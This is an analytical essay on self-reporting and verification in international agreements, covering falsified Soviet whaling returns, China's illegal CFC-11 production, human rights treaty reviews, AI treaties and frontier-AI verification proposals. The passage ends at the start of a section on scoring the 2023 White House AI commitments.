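Soviet planners gave each fleet a production target. As Ivashchenko and colleagues explain, a crew that met its target earned a bonus of 25% of its pay, and one that exceeded it by 20% earned 60%. The planners often set the next year's target at the level the fleet had just reached, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. They took little account of how many whales were left.

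In many places, the fleets could not meet these targets legally. Inspectors aboard the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet recorded that it caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in 1966, or 73%, in violation of the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later, the fleet's superiors sent it two telegrams at once. In one they objected to the killing of undersized whales, and in the other they suggested adding 12,000 tons to the target. Catches fell sharply after the fleet obeyed the first, and the inspectors were then told to help meet the target by all necessary measures.

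This system gave the Soviet Union no reward for reporting truthfully to the IWC. Reporting its whole catch would have exposed its violations and used up its share of the quota early. From 1959 it had agreed to take no more than 20% of the Antarctic limit, but in the 1962–63 season its fleets took almost 34% of the catch. The whales it left out of its reports did not count against its quota, while other countries' reported catches counted against theirs. Norwegian whalers suspected this in 1960, saying that Soviet delegates voted for tight limits because the limits restrained only their competitors. In the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's inequality, the Soviet Union had a great deal to lose by admitting its catches and, with no foreigners aboard its ships, little chance of discovery.

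### How the true logs came out

The planning system that encouraged the false returns also gave officials a reason to keep accurate records, because the ministry paid bonuses for production and needed to know what its fleets had produced. Its biologists also needed real data for their research. The fleets therefore kept a false set of records, which they sent abroad, and a true set, which the authorities classified. Dmitriy Tormosov, who had worked on the fleets as a biologist and inspector, kept more than 57,000 records of individual whales.

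In November 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, told a conference of marine biologists about the illegal catches. In KCAW's *The secret history of Soviet whaling* (2014), Ivashchenko recalled that Yablokov had earlier offered a colleague more data on right whales. The colleague asked whether he meant five, ten or fifteen animals, and Yablokov said a few hundred. After the conference, Yablokov, Tormosov and other former Soviet scientists published the true figures for the Southern Hemisphere. The North Pacific figures took longer because researchers first had to find more of the industry's secret reports in Russian archives.

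The false returns began with the 1948–49 season, about 45 years before the public disclosure. By then, the large illegal catches had ended two decades earlier. Insiders exposed the whaling, just as defectors had exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme a few years before.

Outsiders had some reason to doubt the Soviet reports, however. Soviet whalers returned two metal tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but said they had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. In the early 1960s, three scientists assessing Antarctic stocks for the IWC noticed that other countries' catches per unit of effort were falling steadily while the Soviet figures varied erratically, and they largely ignored the Soviet data. In 1963 the IWC noted a sharp rise in humpback deaths south of Australia, for which the only plausible explanation was a large illegal catch. The Soviet Union had also increased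 its Antarctic fleets from two to four, although two could easily have caught its quota.

None of this led to a formal accusation. Other whaling nations feared that the Soviet Union would leave the agreements if accused, and the IWC had no procedure for hearing such a charge. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, many people at the IWC knew that the Soviet Union was cheating, but probably not how much. Only the logs could show that there were tens of thousands of false entries, because the two tags could prove just a couple.

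### Observers on the ships

Norway first proposed international observers in 1954, and the IWC took 17 years to accept them. The Soviet delegation caused much of the delay. It declined to discuss observers while some whaling nations were outside the convention, then insisted on settling national quotas first, and at one point demanded that the observers on its ships come only from communist countries. A secret Soviet report from 1961 helps explain this reluctance. According to the report, 60% of the whales that Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules, and the fleets would have to give up those catches if international inspection began.

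Large-scale illegal whaling stopped when observers finally came aboard in 1972, but some false returns continued. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. A catcher boat with a forbidden whale would radio the factory ship, whose crew distracted the observer for the half hour or so it took to cut up the whale. The Soviet Antarctic fleets had killed 1,018 blue whales in the 1964–65 season. Observers probably account for much of the drop, but there were also far fewer whales to catch by 1972.

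The choice of observers weakened the scheme further. Soviet fleets carried Japanese observers and Japanese fleets carried Soviet ones, at a time when the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Ivashchenko and Clapham found that the Japanese observers knew about and were complicit in at least some of the remaining illegal catches. A former manager of a Japanese whaling station and a Japanese scientist later described routine falsification of catch figures at Japan's own land stations. It is still unclear how far Japan's ocean-going fleets did the same, partly because no comparable archive has opened.

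### Annual reports on ozone-destroying chemicals

CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, each party must report every year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. Governments compile these figures largely from what companies and customs offices tell them, and send them to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, part of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Other parties can challenge a report through a non-compliance procedure, but inspectors may not enter a factory without the government's consent.

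Smugglers and unlicensed factories do not send their governments figures, and the treaty's reporting rules do little to fill that gap. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information reported by the Parties on illegal trade* explains that parties are "invited", rather than required, to report illegal trade, and only cases they have fully proved.

The treaty required an end to CFC production worldwide by 2010, and annual reports had put CFC-11 production close to zero since 2006. Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs* reports that Chinese authorities said their country had ended industrial use of CFCs in 2007. Old foam would keep leaking CFC-11 for decades, but scientists expected those emissions to decline.

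### What the air measurements showed

Scientists can estimate emissions without asking any government. CFC-11 breaks down very slowly, almost all of it high in the atmosphere, and its amount in the air changes according to a simple balance:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

If the amount of CFC-11 in the air starts to fall more slowly, and the rate at which it breaks down has not changed much, emissions must have risen.

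The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed after 2012. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote stations, where the air is well mixed. The concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Assuming that CFC-11 lasts an average of 57.5 years in the atmosphere, they calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

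Two other measurements supported this. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, so higher emissions should widen the difference in concentration between north and south. That difference had grown by 50%. After 2012, autumn peaks in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to coincide with peaks in other industrial chemicals arriving from eastern Asia, which had already peaked together for years.

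Montzka and colleagues then considered innocent explanations. Changes in upper-atmosphere winds could have slowed the decline, and detailed simulations suggested that they might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But winds could not explain all of it, because simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce the wider gap between the hemispheres. Leaks from old foam would have had to double as a share of the remaining stock within 15 years, which seemed improbable. Accidental production at other chemical plants would probably have been too small, which left unreported new production as the remaining explanation.

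*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to China's coast to catch individual plumes of pollution. The spikes of CFC-11 at these stations had grown since 2012. The researchers ran computer models with weather data to work out which areas the polluted air had crossed. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, and the increase came primarily from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. This increase was 40% to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The source of the rest is uncertain. Stations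 in Europe, North America and Australia detected no sign of an increase in their regions, but much of the world has no station close enough to detect one.

Production must have been much larger than these emissions, since most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent undercover investigators to China, where 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11 to make foam. Laboratory tests also found the gas in foam samples. *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*, published by the agency, estimates illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

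### A misinformed government or a lying one

What the Chinese government said about CFC-11 was wrong. Whether it was lying depends on what its officials knew.

Chinese officials certainly knew of some illegal production. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019) reports official figures of 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, in which the authorities seized 84 tonnes. Knowingly leaving these cases out of the government's account would be a culpable omission. But 84 tonnes in more than eight years is only about 1% of the extra CFC-11 that eastern China was emitting in a single year. Seizures catch only what is in a workshop on one day, so officials may have suspected more, but the seizures do not show that the government knew the true scale.

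Producers and users hid their activity from the authorities. Some factories mislabelled their stocks of CFC-11 as another substance, according to The China Project's *Reports confirm ozone-killing substance in Chinese factories* (2018). In October 2019, China described some of the hidden workshops to the other parties in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). One workshop, behind a seafood-processing plant in Liaoning province, had 145 tonnes of raw material, two sets of equipment and no production records. A ministry that added up the output of licensed producers would have unknowingly left this workshop out.

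Other evidence is less favourable to the government. One factory owner claimed that local officials could warn him before a police check, so parts of the state may have known what the ministry in Beijing did not. In May 2019, a year after Montzka and colleagues published their findings, a centre belonging to the environment ministry still called significant use of CFC-11 in China "impossible". It relied partly on an industry association's calculation that sales of legal foaming agents matched the output of foam. That is weak evidence, because a company secretly using CFC-11 could have told the association it used a legal agent. The centre also cited a 2018 inspection of 1,172 companies that found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them. But inspectors tested products at only about a third of the companies, and some owners may have had warning.

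On this evidence, the Chinese government was probably misinformed at first and then slow to accept the correction. It may also have preferred not to investigate closely, because officials can't be accused of lying about a breach they don't know of. The Soviet fisheries ministry could not plead ignorance, because it received its inspectors' reports and told the inspectors to put the targets first.

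The remedies also differ. A longer form would have done little to stop Soviet cheating, because officials who invented the lengths of whales could have invented other details. But a misinformed government can file a better report if it gets better information. In 2019 China sent supervisors to all 16 plants that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product, and told the plants to install meters to track how much of it they made. Provincial inspectors received portable detectors, and a group of manufacturers offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

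China's account of this crackdown, which UNEP circulated as received, was itself a self-report. Measurements from the stations in South Korea and Japan corroborated it. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that emissions from eastern China were back to their pre-2013 level of about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, although the measurements can't show which mattered more. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it for decades.

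### Five years and 45 years

Scientists reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions in May 2018, between five and six years after it began, and traced much of it to eastern China a year later. Emissions had stayed flat from 2002 to 2012, when scientists expected them to fall, so some unreported production could have started earlier and gone undetected for longer. The Soviet whale catch reports went uncorrected for about eight times as long as the five-to-six-year delay.

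False reports about CFC-11 are easier to detect than false reports about whale catches, mainly because the gas crosses borders. A government can close its archives and keep out inspectors, but it can't stop the gas from reaching an instrument in Japan. CFC-11 is also unusually easy to monitor. It has no known natural source, it lasts for decades, and hardly anyone was allowed to make it after 2010, so an unexplained rise was suspicious. Whaling leaves no such trace, and because some of it was legal, whale meat on a factory ship didn't prove a violation. Many commitments, including an AI company's promise to run a safety test, are closer to whaling because breaking them leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to measure.

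The treaties' members also responded differently to the evidence. In the 1960s the IWC's members could see that humpbacks were vanishing, but they did not pursue the matter. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took up CFC-11 at their next annual meeting, six months after Montzka and colleagues published, and China reported back the following year. Their task was easier, because the scientists had published a figure for the unexplained emissions and nobody had to start by accusing a particular country. Chinese officials could also blame criminals, and arrest some, without admitting that their government had lied, whereas Soviet officials would have had to admit this to correct their catch reports.

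## Reports by states under human rights treaties and AI treaties

The evidence that exposed the Soviet whaling returns and China's CFC-11 production came from outside the reporting process. Under human rights treaties, outsiders can submit such evidence as part of the process. A government describes its own record, groups in the country submit a rival account, and independent experts question the government about both in public. Research on these treaties provides the best evidence that self-reporting does some good. However, this research measures changes in how governments behave, and a government may treat prisoners better while its reports remain as evasive as before.

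### How a human rights review works

The Convention against Torture, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1984, requires its parties to prevent torture, prosecute it and give victims redress. Each party must report on the steps it has taken, first within a year of joining and then every four years. The reports go to the Committee against Torture. The parties elect its ten members, but the members serve as independent experts.

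Many governments now answer a list of questions from the committee instead of writing a free-form report. Campaign groups, lawyers' associations and national human rights commissions can send their own accounts, known as shadow reports. The committee then questions a government delegation at a public meeting in Geneva and publishes its conclusions and recommendations. It asks the government to respond to a few of the recommendations within a year and expects it to address the rest in its next full report. A committee of 23 experts runs a similar cycle for the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which dates from 1979.

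Suppose a government writes that its prosecutors investigate every complaint of torture. The claim would go unchallenged on a form that nobody reads, but under a human rights treaty, a lawyers' association can send the committee a list of 40 complaints that prosecutors ignored, and a committee member can ask the delegation about them by name. The delegation may still lie or change the subject, but it has to do so in front of journalists and the people who compiled the list.

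The committee can't enter a prison as part of this review. A separate body can, but only in states that have accepted an additional protocol. Governments disagreed about the committee's powers when they negotiated the convention in the early 1980s. The political scientists Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, quote the negotiating record, in which some states wanted a strong committee because "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful" and others resisted. The record also contains the argument that self-reporting could make governments more accountable at home, which is roughly what Creamer and Simmons set out to test.

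### Whether reviews reduce torture

Creamer and Simmons assembled original data on the reports that states had submitted to the Committee against Torture, and concluded that going through the reporting process made torture and inhumane treatment less widespread in a country. In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018), they examined CEDAW and again found that reporting and review were associated with better practice.

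The choice of outcome matters because a study that counted new laws, or promises to the committee, would have checked one self-report against another. Researchers who compare torture across countries usually use scales derived from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and a government can't raise its score on those scales by writing a better report to the committee.

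Such scales can be wrong because torturers hide what they do. Monitors have also become more demanding over the decades, and a review may reveal old allegations, so a country can appear to get worse while its prisons improve. Both errors would hide a real benefit. Police who expect scrutiny may also switch to methods that leave no marks, which would make torture appear to fall when it had not.

Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, measured whether states filed reports, the quality of each report, and its responsiveness, meaning how far it dealt with what the committee had asked for. A state's results on these measures can differ widely. For example, a government might send 100 pages on its constitution, on time, and never mention the police station that the committee had asked about. More democratic governments, and especially newly democratic ones, tended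 to submit better reports.

The most useful reports under this system are often unflattering. A government that reports the number of deaths in custody and admits that it prosecuted nobody gives its critics material, which a government with a great deal to hide is less likely to do. So readers who count every admission against a state and every bland paragraph in its favour will tend to rank worse governments above better ones.

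### Why reporting might change conduct

*The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) describes four ways reporting could improve practice. Officials who appear before the treaty committee may come to accept its standards as normal. Governments learn where their systems fail and how to fix them. Domestic groups mobilise around the review. The committee's repeated recommendations gradually make the treaty's general language more precise.

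Diplomats also make the second argument for the annual forms on biological weapons. A justice ministry preparing its report under the torture convention may discover that nobody counts prisoners' complaints, and an official who wants to start counting them can then cite the next report as a reason to fund the work.

Domestic mobilisation puts pressure on the government from inside the country, so it does not require the government to learn or want anything. The review gives campaigners a date, an audience and an official text to criticise. They submit a shadow report, the press covers the hearing, and opposition members quote the recommendations in parliament. Creamer and Simmons support this account with evidence on shadow reporting by civil groups, media attention and legislative activity. This evidence goes beyond a correlation between reporting and torture because it shows activity at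 the intermediate steps. It can't show how much each step contributed, and a country where lawyers, journalists and legislators are free to press the government on torture also has other ways of reducing it.

Under either explanation, the process does not depend on the government's honesty. Campaigners can use a false report nearly as well as a true one if they have the facts to contradict it. But they must also be free to publish those facts, and in the most repressive countries they seldom are.

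### Which states would have improved anyway

States choose whether to join a treaty, whether to report and how carefully to report. If the governments that report were going to improve anyway, reporting will look effective even when it does nothing.

Suppose that 50 of 100 governments are keen on reform and 50 are reluctant. Of the keen ones, 90% file reports and 60% reduce torture. Of the reluctant ones, 40% file and 20% reduce torture. Suppose also that filing has no effect on whether a government reduces torture. Among the 65 governments that file, 31 reduce torture, or 48%. Among the 35 that don't file, nine reduce it, or 26%. An analyst who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that reporting nearly doubled a country's chance of improving.

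Creamer and Simmons's own findings show that the worry is serious. According to *Ratification, Reporting and Rights*, whether a government submits a report depends heavily on its commitment to human rights and its institutional capacity, both of which might reduce torture by themselves. Following the same country over time removes fixed differences between countries, but not this problem. A new democratic government may close secret prisons and write an excellent report in the same year without the report having caused the closures.

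They also found that submission depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do. A government that files mainly because its neighbours have started to is less likely to have already decided on reform, so an improvement there would be better evidence that the review helped. But neighbours may also copy each other's prison reforms, which could produce the same improvement without the review.

*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* deals with a problem that arises before a state files its first report, when it decides whether to join the treaty. A government whose courts are strong enough to enforce the ban on torture gives up more by ratifying than one whose courts will ignore it. Ratifying and complying are therefore a single choice, and testing them separately can mislead. A government with weak courts can join at little risk and continue to torture. The parties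 to a treaty may therefore include both states that find it easy to keep and states that expect no one to enforce it.

Late reports are a further weakness. In 2012 Navi Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief, reported that states had submitted only 16% of the reports due in 2010 and 2011 on time, and about a third within a year of the deadline. She added that the committees already had a backlog and were coping only because so many states failed to report. When reviews are six or eight years apart, campaigners have little to organise around. When most parties are late, an overdue report is also weak evidence of torture, just as a missing form was weak evidence of biological weapons.

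Together, the studies make it likely that reviews do some good in countries where campaigners can work and at least some officials want to improve. The studies do not show how much good reviews do, or that they would stop a government determined to torture.

### Breaches that nobody intended

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, gives the best-known explanation of why questions and recommendations can change what states do without the threat of penalties. They argued that most states intend to keep most of their treaty promises because they negotiated them to suit their interests, and that officials keep to existing obligations partly because recalculating the advantages every day would take too much time and effort. When states fall short, it is usually because the treaty's language is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry it out, or the necessary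 social and economic changes take time.

If that is right, punishing the offender usually won't fix the problem. A ministry that has misread the treaty needs an explanation, and one with no forensic doctors needs money and training. Chayes and Chayes therefore favoured the managerial approach, in which treaty bodies rely on reporting, technical help, dispute settlement and persistent discussion. Reports are meant to diagnose problems, so a state that admits a failure should get help rather than a sanction. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, this keeps the penalty for admitting a breach very low.

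This account fits governments that file biological weapons forms only after a training course, and it probably fits China's early failure to report its CFC-11 factories. It doesn't fit the Soviet whaling fleets, because they broke the rules knowingly.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They didn't dispute that compliance is generally high, but argued that this may be because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. A country with no whaling fleet will comply perfectly with a ban on whaling, but its compliance doesn't show that whaling bans need no enforcement.

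As a treaty gets deeper, its parties give up more by complying and gain more by cheating, so it takes a larger penalty to hold them to it. Good compliance without enforcement is to be expected when treaties are shallow, so a record of it is a poor guide to whether states would comply with a deep one.

The depth of a human rights treaty varies from country to country. The ban on torture requires almost no change from a state whose police do not torture and a great deal from one whose police routinely do. Creamer and Simmons's results partly answer Downs and his colleagues, since a government that improves its conduct because of a review is doing something it would not otherwise have done. But the improvement may have come mainly from governments that found it fairly easy. None of the results show that a review can get a government to give up something it regards as vital.

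### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI also relies on state reports. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also adopt measures on matters such as discrimination, privacy, oversight and risk assessment, and give people a way to complain (Council of Europe, 2024).

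Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to deal with the risks from private companies. The treaty does not set an interval for the later reports. The Conference decides the format and process for reporting.

This leaves out several features of the human rights cycle. Independent experts conduct the reviews on torture, whereas the Conference is made up of representatives of the governments that file the reports. It may hold public hearings "where appropriate" and propose ways to bring in expertise, but the text gives campaign groups no established role in the reporting process. The Conference could create one in its rules, which it must adopt by consensus. If Creamer and Simmons are right about why reporting works, whether it does so will matter more than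 the number of questions on the form.

The duty is also to report "activities undertaken", which in practice will mostly mean laws and policies. A government could truthfully list a new law, an ethics board and a training scheme while its welfare agency kept using a discriminatory algorithm, and someone outside the agency would have to report that.

States can leave some activities out of their reports. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could spend months training a very powerful model, and the government would ordinarily have nothing to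 report until the company made it available. Because these exclusions are lawful, a reader can't tell whether a gap in a report conceals a breach, an exempt programme or nothing.

The treaty is even looser about companies. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it may either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activities to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly strong, since a party that ignored companies altogether would be in breach. But a party that chooses its own measures also largely sets the standard by which others will judge its report.

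The parties' first choices illustrate the difference. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which its statement doesn't specify, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, an official log of signatures and formal statements. The EU will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before the treaty opened for signature. The commitment is therefore shallow for the EU in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, and the EU's report can describe rules it would have had anyway. Ratifying may still make those rules harder to abandon.

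The treaty isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to the Council of Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU had ratified the treaty by late September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but this doesn't count towards the three because the EU is not a member state of the Council.

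Even if four more signatories had ratified on the day of that report, 25 September, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 January 2027, and the first reports would not have been due until the end of 2028. Until then, general treaty law obliges the signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but they have no reports to file. According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh uses the term "expressive hard law" for this arrangement, in which governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules on AI before the rules bind them.

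### UNESCO's questionnaire on AI ethics

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, covers far more countries. Its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is a guideline for national laws and strategies and is not legally binding, but UNESCO says members "need to report back to the global community" on what they have done.

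UNESCO usually collects such reports by sending governments a questionnaire about every four years. Its staff combine the answers into a single report for the member states, which can then decide where to direct advice and training. No committee questions ministers about their answers. The G7's Hiroshima questionnaire, by contrast, is answered by AI developers. UNESCO also offers governments a longer readiness assessment, which covers their laws, social conditions, research and education, economy and technical infrastructure. This assessment helps a country find gaps, but because it measures preparedness, a low score does not necessarily mean that the country has broken a commitment.

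Combining the answers is reasonable for learning what kind of help governments want. The serious drawback for judging compliance is that the total hides any one country's evasive reply. Non-participation can also distort the total. Suppose 80 of the 193 members answered and 60 of them said they had a policy on AI ethics. A summary could accurately report that 75% of respondents claimed to have a policy, but only 31% of all members would be known to claim one. The true share would probably be between those figures, and closer to 31% if governments without a policy are the ones that don't reply.

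"Policy" is also a broad category. A government could answer yes if it had only a page of principles or if it had a law enforced by a regulator. The questionnaire can show which governments are willing to say that they have acted, and campaigners in those countries can then ask to see the result. That would begin the human rights cycle, but the campaigners would have to organise the rest of it themselves.

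### Declarations in proposed treaties on frontier AI

No treaty limits the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but researchers have proposed how one might work. In most of these proposals, states would make declarations about their data centres and training runs, which would give inspectors and intelligence agencies specific claims to check against other evidence.

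Nuclear inspectors already check states' declarations against physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated several operations, and American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused access to both sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its declaration was probably false, but it was precise enough for inspectors to contradict with laboratory evidence, unlike a statement such as "we have a small research programme".

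The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that shows what states might declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. States would have to place any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities, where monitors could watch what it was doing.

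The two limits are consistent. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to be of much use, while ten thousand would need about three days.

To check the list of facilities, monitors could begin with chip records. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so production and sales figures should show roughly how many a country has acquired:

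chips unaccounted for = chips acquired − chips declared − chips broken or resold

Small errors in chip records leave room for large violations. If a country had acquired a million H100s and the records were accurate to within 1%, 10,000 chips could be missing without arousing suspicion. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, some 35 times the draft's limit and more than outside analysts estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Existing records are much less accurate. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

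Other sources could narrow the gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, examines ten ways to detect unauthorised AI training or data centres. Some need no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Others require inspectors to enter data centres, chip factories or AI companies, and the rest depend on chips that report their location or use.

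Satellites and power records work best for detecting very large sites. The 10,000 chips in the example, with their cooling and other equipment, would draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. An analyst might well notice a new building with its own substation, but a state could also put the chips in an old factory or divide them among several ordinary data centres. Dividing them would make training slower and more complicated, and more people would have to know about it.

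A state's report could also omit what happens inside a declared data centre. The operator might admit to having the chips but say that they are running a weather model, or report only half of a training run. Satellite images can't show whether such a report is true. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints on a sample of chips. Inspectors could expose a false account this way without repeating the whole run. The method requires suitable chips, access to them and confidence that the sample includes any that the state would rather hide, so inspectors first need an accurate count of the chips.

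Whistleblowers can report what a training run was for, which a power bill or a photograph would not reveal. They were decisive in exposing the Soviet weapons programme. But a state can choose its staff carefully, keep each team ignorant of the others' work and threaten to imprison anyone who talks. A treaty can do little to protect an engineer whose own government is violating it.

### When secrecy has strategic value

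Creamer and Simmons argue that their findings on torture matter broadly for international regulation because so many agreements rely mainly on self-reporting. That is plausible for the Council of Europe's treaty and UNESCO's recommendation. A person wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm can complain, a lawyer can collect similar cases, and a newspaper can publish them before the government's next report. Officials may also be glad to learn that one of their systems doesn't work. For this to work under the treaty, its Conference would still have to hear from those lawyers.

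A state that secretly trains a powerful model in breach of a treaty is in a different position, because it would lose something valuable by admitting it. Kaplow and Shavell's inequality treats the benefit of a violation as already in hand. Suppose instead that a secret programme is worth *v* to the state, and that the state loses the programme whether it confesses or others discover it. Confessing now costs *r* + *v*, and concealing costs an average of *p* × (*s* + *v*). The state will confess only if

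*p* ≥ (*r* + *v*) ÷ (*s* + *v*)

In the example from the first section, *r* was 10 and *s* was 50, so a 20% chance of discovery was enough when the programme had no continuing value. If the programme is worth 50, the threshold rises to 60%. If it is worth 950, the threshold rises to 96%, and forgiving confession entirely would lower it only to 95%. The managerial approach, which works by making admissions less damaging, would therefore do little here. A heavier penalty for concealment would help, but the penalty would have to be 970, slightly more than the programme is worth, to bring the threshold down to 50%. Few states could impose such a penalty on a great power.

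The domestic pressure that appears to help against torture may also be missing under AI treaties. A secret training run has no identifiable victims to bring a complaint. If voters believe a rival country is cheating, many may want their own government to cheat too. Campaigners who expose their government's cheating risk prosecution for revealing state secrets.

The two kinds of treaty also have different standards for success. A review process that reduces torture in 20 of 150 countries does a great deal of good even if the other 130 ignore it, because people's protection from torture in one country doesn't depend on whether police in another obey the treaty. But each of the few states able to train frontier AI models would accept a limit largely because the others had, and strong evidence that one was cheating could lead the rest to abandon it. Each state would need to be confident that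 every other was complying, and it would need to detect violations quickly, since a hidden training run might take three months. Parties to the torture convention report every four years.

Declarations would still help honest states in such a treaty, much as the biological weapons forms do. A cheating state would have to make its false list consistent with chip sales, electricity records and whatever its engineers might say, and keep it consistent in every later declaration. The difficulty of doing this would depend almost entirely on how much of the other evidence its rivals could obtain.

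## The 2023 White House commitments, scored from what companies published

Many AI companies have made promises directly to governments. The first major set came in July 2023, when President Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments by seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in a second round that September (White House, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

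### Eight promises and no report form

The promises fill three pages of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and cover eight subjects.

| Subject | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and each other about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards |
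| Model weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses |
| Provenance | Label audio and images that their AI systems produce |
| Public reporting | Publish what their models can and can't do, suitable uses and safety test results |
| Societal risks | Do research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and protect children |
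| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about AI |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the company's safeguards.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so read literally it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not undo the commitments.

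The White House did not give the companies a reporting form, a deadline or an office to report to. Several companies posted their own accounts of what they had done. A year after the first announcement, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied.

### From eight promises to 480 judgements

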